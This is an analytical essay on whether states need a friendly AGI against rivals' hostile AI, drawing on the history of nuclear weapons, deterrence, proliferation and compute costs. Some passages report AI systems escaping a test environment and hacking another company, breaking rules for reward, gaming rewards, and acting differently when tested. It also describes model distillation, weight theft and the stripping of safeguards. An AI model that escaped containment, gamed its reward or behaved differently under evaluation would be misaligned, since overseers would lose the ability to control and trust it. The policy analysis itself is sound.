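# Whether a friendly AGI is needed against hostile AI built by rival states, and what the comparison with nuclear weapons shows

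## The argument, its terms and the nuclear comparison

Governments increasingly treat artificial intelligence as a source of national power, and they disagree about how a country should protect itself from a rival's powerful AI. One proposal is to build a stronger system first and stay ahead. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made this case on November 20, 2026, the day after President Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that American labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks. AsiaOne carried the Reuters report of his remarks as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

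Bessent had put the stakes higher in September, when he said at a Breitbart event that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He holds this view while helping to set up a dialogue with Beijing on shared AI risks (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Others share it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a US commission on China that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI, and they quote Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The three philosophers and political scientists think the policy is a mistake.

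Bessent was talking about models that already exist. The full argument reaches further, to systems more capable than any person, and it has five premises:

1. No one can unmake powerful AI once it exists, or confine it to the country that built it.
2. Rival governments will build it, whatever anyone else does.
3. Their systems may be hostile.
4. Only an AI of comparable power can counter a hostile one.
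5. A responsible state or company can build a friendly one in time.

The conclusion is that it should do so, and do so first.

The premises about permanence, rivalry and hostility describe a danger, but the case for a friendly AGI depends mainly on the claim that only AI can counter AI. Without that claim, a state might do as well with better-secured networks, a treaty or a threat of retaliation.

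Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. Premise 4 requires only comparable power, which a country could achieve a year after its rival, but the conclusion requires being first. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the latecomer never catches up. The usual reason given for this is the prospect of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help to design successively better AI systems, so that a lead of a few months widens instead of closing. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably already visible in the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on. The leading state might end up with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which take time however intelligent the AI is.

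The word "lead" can also refer to more than one kind of advantage. In May, Bessent gave the American lead as the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails at all, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). But evidence that a lead makes a rival willing to negotiate is not evidence that it stops cyberattacks, or vice versa.

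Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race: the rival may win, the race may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of whatever it produces. A government could accept every premise on the list and still decline to race because of these dangers.

### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at almost all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. The Trump administration confusingly uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the technology in general, so when Bessent talks about military decisions "that SI makes", he does not necessarily mean superhuman AI.

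Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and how to recognise it. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved closer, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade. A few say it is already here.

An AI model begins as a very large set of numbers. Training runs data through them on specialised chips and repeatedly adjusts them until the outputs improve. Compute means the chips and the computing time, which are expensive and hard to hide in quantity. Model weights are the finished numbers, stored in a file that is easy to copy. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. If the developer lets anyone download the file, the model is called an open-weight model. In the dispute about rivals, the belief that no one can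 confine AI rests mainly on how easily the weights can be copied, while hopes of slowing a rival down rest mainly on compute being expensive and hard to hide.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its makers or users intend. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways alignment can fail. First, designers may specify the wrong objective. In reinforcement learning, where a system earns a numerical reward for approved behaviour, capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Second, the system may learn a wrong goal, which is harder to detect. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, and the trainers see only the behaviour, so a wrong goal may become apparent only in conditions unlike those of training. Tests are a weak safeguard against this because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change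 their behaviour.

A friendly AI is one that reliably acts for people's good, and it matters which people. Bessent wants models that are friendly to the country that builds them, while writers who worry about losing control of AI usually want a system friendly to everyone. Alignment alone doesn't ensure either. If a hostile government builds the AI, aligning it better with its makers makes it worse for everyone else.

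### Three kinds of hostile AI

The simplest kind of hostile AI is a tool that obeys a hostile government. On December 4, 2026, The New York Times reported, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into several US agencies, including sensitive networks of the CIA and the FBI. The hackers used Artex, an AI-powered program that can automate attacks and let hackers move quickly from one organisation to the next. Reuters, whose account The Jerusalem Post published as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, could not verify the report, and China has historically denied such accusations. If the officials are right, the AI worked as its users wanted.

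In a case like this, the people to influence are in the government behind the attack. That government has its own networks, trade and territory to lose. Others can threaten it, bargain with it or make its attacks fail.

An AI system can also turn hostile when it stops doing what its makers intended. In July 2026, systems that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models and data for other developers, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations that followed as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them when doing so brings a reward. An expert in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* drew the political lesson that what happens inside such companies now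 affects everyone outside them.

No government ordered that intrusion, and the company responsible was American, so threatening Beijing would not have helped. Alignment research and tighter containment would have, and they help whichever country does them, while building AGI faster does not. Rendall and colleagues' chief worry about striving to reach AGI first is that competitors will cut corners on safety, which makes this kind of hostile AI more likely, and as likely to come from one's own side as from the enemy's.

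The remaining kind is the stolen or copied system. In September 2026 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in an advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese companies. Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a "teacher". Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, notes that it is a well-established and often legitimate way to gain capability cheaply. The agencies objected to the means and the scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they accused six firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American systems since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale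 AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that Anthropic had earlier counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models by three of the six firms, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also reports that China rejected the American allegations on September 9.

Just Security cautions that it is hard to measure from outside how much the copyists gained. Distillation produces only an imitation of a model, whereas a thief who took the weights would have the original, and the laboratories look exposed to such theft. The Financial Times reported in December, citing two unnamed people, that the leading labs stand at or just below level three on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Building a stronger system at home does not in itself protect against theft, because that system is what the thief wants. The remedies are to guard the weights and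 control more closely who gets access.

Real cases can belong to more than one kind. Artex was open-source, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that its author withdrew it on October 8, but that the FBI says modified copies and a paid edition are still in use. One of the copies contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in. A government's weapon may therefore be a program it downloaded, and if that government promised to stop using it, everyone else with a copy could still use it.

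Premise 3 is therefore easy to accept, but the right response depends on the kind of threat. A lead in AI is a plausible defense against an AI that obeys the rival state using it, which is the case Bessent had in mind. A lead protects against theft only if the leader can keep its own system secure. If the threat is an AI that no longer does what its makers intended, racing to get ahead may do more harm than good.

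### The nuclear background

In 1938, scientists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that releases a bomb's energy. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the following month. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. The United States was therefore the only country with the bomb for four years, but this head start did not stop its main rival from building one.

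Deterrence followed. It means preventing an act by making whoever is considering it expect to lose more than they would gain. In the simplest version, a state holds back when the probability of retaliation, multiplied by the damage it would do, is greater than what the attack could win. Even a threat of terrible damage therefore fails to deter if nobody believes it will be carried out.

The weapons behind the threat also have to survive an attack. If one side could destroy all of the other's weapons in a single blow, the other could not retaliate, and in a crisis each side would have a reason to fire first. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States secured it largely by putting missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers, where an enemy could not find them. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side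 can destroy the other even after being struck first.

A nuclear missile in a submarine protects a city only because the enemy expects retaliation. It cannot intercept an attack, so it is a deterrent rather than a defence in the ordinary sense. An AI that found and repaired the holes in a country's networks would defend the country by making attacks fail. People who say that the answer to AI must be another AI, as the answer to the bomb was another bomb, often switch from deterrence to defence without noticing.

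The other main response was arms control, in which rivals agreed to limit the number, type or use of their weapons. Each wanted verification, some means of checking that the other complied. Some treaties cut the two superpowers' arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed proliferation, the spread of the weapons to more states. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the treaty's non-nuclear members do not divert civilian material to bombs.

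### How the comparison works, and when it counts as evidence

Writers on AI have drawn on nearly all of this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI and sorts them into four problem areas.

One group studies the early years of a transformative technology, especially 1938 to 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory and some tried to control or prevent it. Katja Grace examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to keep fission research secret and found that it had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb. He concluded that even with security of that standard, an AI project's key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

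A larger body of work concerns strategy between states. Most of these scholars avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race because AI, unlike a weapon, is a general-purpose technology. Some apply the logic of deterrence, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed condition in which states expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that seeks dominance. Others model the race itself. Stafford and colleagues combined the security dilemma of nuclear rivals, in which each side's precautions alarm the other, with the economics of patent races. In their model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

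Works on international institutions discuss whether AI needs an agency like the IAEA. Most stress that the IAEA model fits AI badly, because software is harder to monitor than uranium and private companies do most of the building. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing that verification could become manageable if it focused on chips. The last area, domestic safety regulation, has the least to do with hostile states. Researchers there take ideas from the rules for nuclear power plants, such as requiring developers to show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold.

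Critics object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to help. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten similarities and ten differences in a table and judge the differences more significant. Both technologies pose catastrophic risks and have civilian as well as military uses. Only AI is general-purpose, often openly available and steadily becoming cheaper, and only AI gives advantages that do not level off. The last difference matters to the case for a lead in AI, because a state that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more warheads but may keep gaining from more capable AI. But counting similarities and differences cannot decide whether a given lesson transfers.

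Hatz replies to the critics that much of the literature never needed a close resemblance between AI and nuclear weapons, and she identifies three uses of the comparison that do not require one. First, the nuclear field supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing a strategic situation precisely, including how AI differs from the nuclear case. Second, it offers lessons about what will not work. Third, it widens the range of policies people can imagine. Statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, so proposals on that scale for AI are at least respectable.

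This is right within limits, but Hatz's method favours the result. She searched for works that explicitly draw on nuclear history for insights about AI, and excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. Most short pieces that dismiss the comparison would fail those conditions, so her sample leans towards writers who already thought the comparison worth making.

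The three uses of the nuclear comparison also prove less than they may seem to. Calling a standoff between AI powers "deterrence" doesn't show that anyone would be deterred. The fact that governments once considered a bold plan doesn't show that it would have worked. Drawing a cautionary lesson requires knowing why a nuclear policy failed or succeeded. A failed policy is a warning for AI only if the cause of the failure is present again, while a successful one shouldn't be counted on if its success depended on something AI lacks.

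This applies even more strongly to predictions based on nuclear history. Hatz reports that several of the scholars she reviewed acknowledge that the nuclear age is a single case that cannot be rerun, and that the record of it may be biased. With only one case, a pattern alone is very weak evidence, so a nuclear precedent supports a conclusion about AI only if the mechanism behind it also applies to AI.

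Ord's point about spies passes this test fairly well. People who knew the Manhattan Project's secrets gave them to a government that wanted them, and AI companies also employ people who know valuable secrets that governments are eager to learn. The record of nuclear inspectors applies less well to AI. Inspectors track a physical, radioactive material that every nuclear bomb needs. Model weights are data, and chips, though physical, emit nothing that a detector could find.

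Nuclear history has some lessons for two of the three kinds of hostile AI, obedient tools and stolen systems. Governments have threatened each other with nuclear weapons, and people have feared the theft of these weapons for as long as the arsenals have existed. There is hardly any parallel for the third kind, an AI that acquires its own aims. A warhead can go off by accident, but it cannot acquire an aim, so the people who built the bomb in 1945 did not have to ask whether it would be friendly.

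## Whether powerful AI could be unmade once it exists

The argument for a friendly AGI starts from the premise that no one can unmake powerful AI once it exists. People have long held the same view of nuclear weapons. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, quotes a group of prominent American defence scholars who wrote that the discovery of nuclear weapons, like the discovery of fire, "cannot be undone", and that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". These are different claims, because people can put out a fire while still knowing how to make one.

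People who say a technology cannot be unmade may mean that people will never forget how to make it, that no one can destroy what has already been built, that no one can shut down the means of making more, or that users depend on it too heavily to give it up. Nuclear weapons and AI differ in most of these respects.

### Knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (American Journal of Sociology, 1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could at least partly lose the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. People pass on tacit knowledge by working side by side, so it can die out if a generation stops practising. If bomb design and testing stopped for long enough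 (they suggested two generations), a state that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them, even if it still had the old diagrams.

Their first evidence is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By early 1943 physicists already had the idea of the bomb, and Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told a colleague that building one would be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists, their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. They had to learn how to cast explosives without bubbles, mould plutonium and fire many detonators at the same instant. In July 1944 they abandoned one of their two main designs because plutonium from reactors would have started the chain reaction too early.

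The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. They heard that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

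The spread of the bomb is further evidence of this. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, gave the Soviet team a detailed description of the American bomb, yet they still needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and still needed five years. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and software from Western companies but had no bomb after some fifteen years. This was partly because Israel bombed its reactor, but Iraq also lacked skilled people.

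A later American episode shows how large the effect can be. In 2000 the US nuclear weapons agency began to refurbish a submarine warhead that contains a material called Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, an audit for Congress, the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late. It did recover the skill, and said in a response published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

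The main reply to the uninvention argument, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept, is that rebuilding a technology is easier once people know it is possible. Before 1945 the Soviet government had only a modest research project. After Hiroshima it gave the bomb top priority, partly because it now knew the effort would succeed. Later builders also knew which materials and designs had worked, and could use skills developed for nuclear power and anti-tank charges. In the secret Nth Country Experiment, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, according to Nautilus, but most of the difficulties MacKenzie and Spinardi describe come after the design is on paper.

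The two sociologists also acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. Most national programmes had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The designers they interviewed had a reason to stress experience and judgment, since many opposed a ban on testing. MacKenzie is probably right that tacit knowledge works like friction. It slows a state down, which gives others time to notice.

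This obstacle is smaller for AI. Engineers who manage large training runs have skills that no manual contains, but much of the recipe for an AI model is software that can be run directly. The Soviet engineers had Fuchs's description and still had to teach themselves to cast explosives, whereas someone with a laboratory's training code, its data and enough chips could repeat much of the work by starting the program. Far more people also have knowledge of AI. The United States had about fifty good bomb designers, whereas thousands of experts answered the 2023 survey of AI forecasts alone. Few of those experts could train a leading model now, but many could learn how to do it.

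The coding agents that AI engineers now rely on further weaken the case that AI could be unmade. In the 1990s MacKenzie and Spinardi could describe tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human skill into machines. But a model that can help write and debug training software preserves some of that skill in a file, which remains available after the engineers retire. So short of a catastrophe, people will not forget how to build the present kind of AI.

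### The finished object

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons itself and then voluntarily given them up. It had six bombs and most of a seventh. Each of the six contained an estimated 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled on 26 February 1990.

According to a technical history by SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, South Africa's engineers were careful with the uranium but rather careless with everything else. In 1991 they removed the uranium from the bombs, recast it into ingots and returned it to the country's nuclear research centre, while an independent auditor, the physicist Wynand Mouton, checked that none was missing. They stored the rest of each bomb until 1993, in case the government changed its mind, then cut up the gun barrels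 and put many other parts back on the shelf. South African History Online estimates that the government destroyed 12,000 documents. But the engineers kept a full set of manufacturing records for each bomb so that outsiders could confirm what had existed. They also paid little attention to the computer programs.

South Africa kept its uranium too. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) put the stock at about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade material, enough for about six bombs of the old design, and under international inspection. The country therefore gave up its bombs but kept the knowledge and the material. This worked because a bomb is useless without its uranium, and because inspectors can weigh uranium.

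Nobody could do for a model's weights what Mouton did for the uranium. An ingot sent to the research centre is no longer in the bomb, but copying a file leaves the original in place, and the copy is just as good. A company with the only copies of a model could delete them all, but it would have trouble proving to a suspicious rival that no other copy existed.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Users can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products that give no sign of its origin, as the chairmen of two congressional committees stress in a report for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They give the example of Zhipu, a Chinese company. In September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview,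 an American model whose makers had thought it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen add that anyone can remove the Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. If Zhipu took down the download page, existing copies would still work, much as copies of the hacking tool Artex did after its author withdrew it.

The claim that no one can destroy the object is therefore false for bombs and closely guarded models, but true for released models. However, weights do nothing until someone runs them on chips, so many of the proposals Hatz reviewed treat chips, not weights, as AI's counterpart to uranium.

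### The means of production

Making the material for a nuclear bomb takes an industry. MacKenzie notes that, at the peak, 45,000 people were building the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. A government can close plants on that scale, and it is hard to reopen them in secret. South Africa decided to stop enriching uranium for weapons in 1985, years before it gave up its bombs, because of the enormous cost.

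The most capable AI also depends on a narrow industrial base. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Manufacturers print the finest circuits on these chips with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells. A factory that uses them costs many billions of dollars, and its engineers need years of trial and error before most of the chips they make work. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces most of the world's leading AI chips. The argument about tacit knowledge applies much better to these factories than to AI software. A state that stole the drawings for a lithography machine would still have to learn how to build one, much as the Soviet bomb team in 1945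 had to learn how to build a bomb from stolen designs.

Chips also wear out, which in this one respect makes AI easier to unmake than nuclear weapons. Heat and electric current gradually damage their wiring and transistors, and the memory, power supplies and cooling around them fail as well. If the factories stopped, the world's supply of working AI hardware would shrink over several years, though owners could make it last longer by running the chips gently or keeping some in reserve. Uranium-235, by contrast, has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the uranium that South Africa enriched in the 1970s would still work in a bomb.

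Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. Suppose that a training run that produces some dangerous capability costs $1 billion today, that chip prices stay the same, and that researchers cut the compute required threefold each year. After five years, the run would cost $1 billion divided by 3^5, or about $4 million. A medium-sized business could then afford a project that only a few companies and governments can afford today.

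Threefold is close to the best-known published estimate, which Scher and colleagues cite. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The range makes a large difference over five years:

| Compute needed halves every | Fall per year | Cost of the $1 billion run after five years | Time until it costs $10 million |
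|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | $51 million | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | $5.5 million | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | $0.24 million | 2.8 years |

The estimate is based on models built up to 2023. The rate may well be higher now that AI systems help with the research, and cheaper chips would lower the cost further.

Nuclear designers never had a run of efficiency gains like the one in AI. According to SIPRI, South African engineers guessed that a more sophisticated design would give them two or three times as many bombs from the same uranium. They could make that gain only once, whereas AI researchers have been making gains of that size every year.

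A ban that only limited the size of training runs would therefore weaken quickly. Scher and colleagues would forbid runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, developers could match that model within the limit after about fifteen months. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would eventually restrict ordinary computing, or also slow the research that reduces the compute needed. The proposal restricts research for this reason.

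How long a ban could hold depends on the capability's starting cost and on how quickly research lowers it. On the figures in the table, controlling chips alone would keep a $1 billion capability out of reach of anyone with only $10 million for three to eight years. A $100 billion capability would take about nine years to fall to $10 million at the middle rate. These periods would be longer if the ban slowed research, as it probably would, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running many experiments on the chips it would restrict. A ban might last a decade, perhaps more, but it is hard to see how it could be permanent without a level of research supervision that no government has yet attempted.

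### The dependence of users

Hardly anyone in South Africa needed the bomb. SIPRI found that the armed forces had no use for it in open country and seem to have resented the cost. Its strongest supporter was Armscor, the state arms company, which gained money and prestige from it. When South Africa gave it up, a few officials were disappointed and some engineers had to look for new jobs.

An essay in Common Dreams argues, hopefully, that societies can drop useless technologies without forgetting them. It gives the example of digging harbours with hydrogen bombs, which the physicist Edward Teller once proposed and few people now want to do. But this argument doesn't apply to a technology that people find useful. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes lasting disarmament as dismantling the whole network of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs that sustains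 the weapons. For AI, that network would include a large part of the economy.

The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), published on November 20 by House chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, is the best recent evidence on dependence. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as their main examples. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (2026). The models appeal to companies because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

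The chairmen fear that Chinese AI models will repeat what happened with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. In their foreword for the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen write that replacing AI models "can take months of work", and that finding all the altered copies is much harder than finding a radio on a tower. Smalley reports them as warning that removing Chinese AI models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions, but the chairmen give those figures for the earlier cases.

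A company can bear months of work. The chairmen also want the country to build an American alternative, which gives them a reason to make the dependence sound severe. And they are discussing a switch from one model to another, after which the company still has AI. Companies would resist far more if a government asked them to do without AI altogether. Even so, governments have removed asbestos and leaded petrol from economies that relied on both, though it took decades and a great deal of money. The problem has not yet arisen for superintelligence, because no business has had it to depend on.

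### What permanence does and does not establish

For AI, the claim about knowledge is true, and so is the claim about the object once a developer has released the weights. The claim about production is false for the most advanced systems as long as they need large numbers of chips from a few factories. Dependence on AI makes giving it up more expensive each year, but not impossible.

The fact that the world cannot forget AI does not show that no one can prevent a rival from building or running it, though people who argue for building a friendly AGI first tend to assume it does. South Africa's nuclear programme is a counterexample. In 1994 its engineers still knew how to make a bomb, and the uranium was still in the country. But the government no longer wanted a bomb, and the engineers could not have used the uranium without inspectors noticing.

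A dangerous model that anyone can download and run on a few ordinary machines is both impossible to forget and nearly impossible to stop, because the file contains the finished product as well as the knowledge. The systems that matter most to the argument would be easier to stop, even though the knowledge of how to build them would remain, because they would need huge data centres and nobody has yet published their weights.

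Superintelligence may not exist yet, so governments can still ask whether to build it. When diplomats first tried to bring the atomic bomb under international control in 1946, the United States had already exploded three, and everyone knew that the weapon worked. One reason to take the question seriously is that Stalin's government committed itself fully to building a bomb only in 1945, after the Americans had shown that it was possible. A state that built the first superintelligence, even a friendly superintelligence, would give its rivals the same proof.

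## How AI spreads compared with nuclear weapons

Governments know that nuclear weapons are possible, but building them has been hard enough to stop most countries. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. More than sixty years later only nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. AI has spread much faster. The best models that anyone can download are months behind the best that the leading companies sell.

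### Why only nine states have the bomb

Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and it is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous effort. Plutonium comes from reactors, and workers have to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), about 60% of the Manhattan Project's spending went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and 20% to Hanford, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, took 4%.

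Controlling the ore would not have stopped other countries for long. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain held about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but low-grade ore is too common for anyone to monopolise. Processing the ore is harder than getting it, and is difficult to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that enriching uranium or extracting plutonium either produces detectable emissions or requires large, visible plants. A state could, however, assemble the finished weapon in a small laboratory. Monitors therefore track fissile material, because producing it is the main obstacle to building a bomb and the best warning that a state is trying to build one.

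The IAEA counts this material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, allowing for waste. The Hiroshima bomb, an inefficient design, used about twice that much uranium-235. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, which are never exact. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, then 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could disappear within the margin of error. Inspectors also leave seals and cameras in place between visits, which help to detect removals that the measurements would miss.

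Inspectors also used to look mainly where governments told them to. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had a large secret weapons programme, partly at undeclared sites, and that inspectors had missed most of it. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Allison and Herzog point out that detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis, while the technologies that help a state hide a programme improve steadily because businesses want them for other purposes. They count AI among these technologies, since a model trained on the scientific literature could do the work of some of the experts a bomb programme lacks.

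Most countries accept inspections because of the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The others promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

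Many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, often because an ally's weapons already protected them. Japan and West Germany relied on American security guarantees. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s and gave it up when the United States put the alliance in question. Security guarantees reduced demand for the bomb while controls on nuclear material reduced the supply, and it is uncertain which mattered more.

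Only nine countries have the bomb, but this record is less reassuring about great powers. By Ord's dates, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, Britain seven years after, France fifteen and China nineteen, all before the treaty existed. The treaty kept the bomb from smaller countries, usually with Washington and Moscow both supporting the effort, but it has never stopped a great power that was determined to get one. American advocates of an AI race worry about China, whose position is closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1945 than to that of South Korea in 1975.

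### How AI capability spreads

The simplest way for AI to spread is the open release of a model's weights. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in *Open-weight models*, a running record kept by the research group Epoch AI. Open models are also cheap to use. Britain's AI Security Institute ran several models through simulated attacks on a company network. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long run at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that got just as far.

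A thief can copy the same file. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Because the file is so large, its owner can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave its servers. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy, and someone may notice. But the leading labs are reportedly at or just below level three on RAND's five-level security scale. RAND designed that level to keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A lab would need level five to withstand a determined effort by the most capable states. A thief still needs chips to run the stolen model, and gets none of the improvements its owner makes afterwards.

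Distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, doesn't require a break-in. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes this as partly an attempt to offset American limits on chips. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. It says the weak results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in tests of cyberattack skills fit the accusation. One possible reason is that distillation passes on only the skills that appear in the original model's answers, and American companies restrict their models' help with cyberattacks.

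Developers who rely on distillation have trouble overtaking the model they copy, but they can stay close behind it and speed up when the leader does. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate the capability China develops at home from the capability it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They think the current gap matters less than how large it would be if American companies slowed down. The more China depends on American models, the less it would gain from an American pause.

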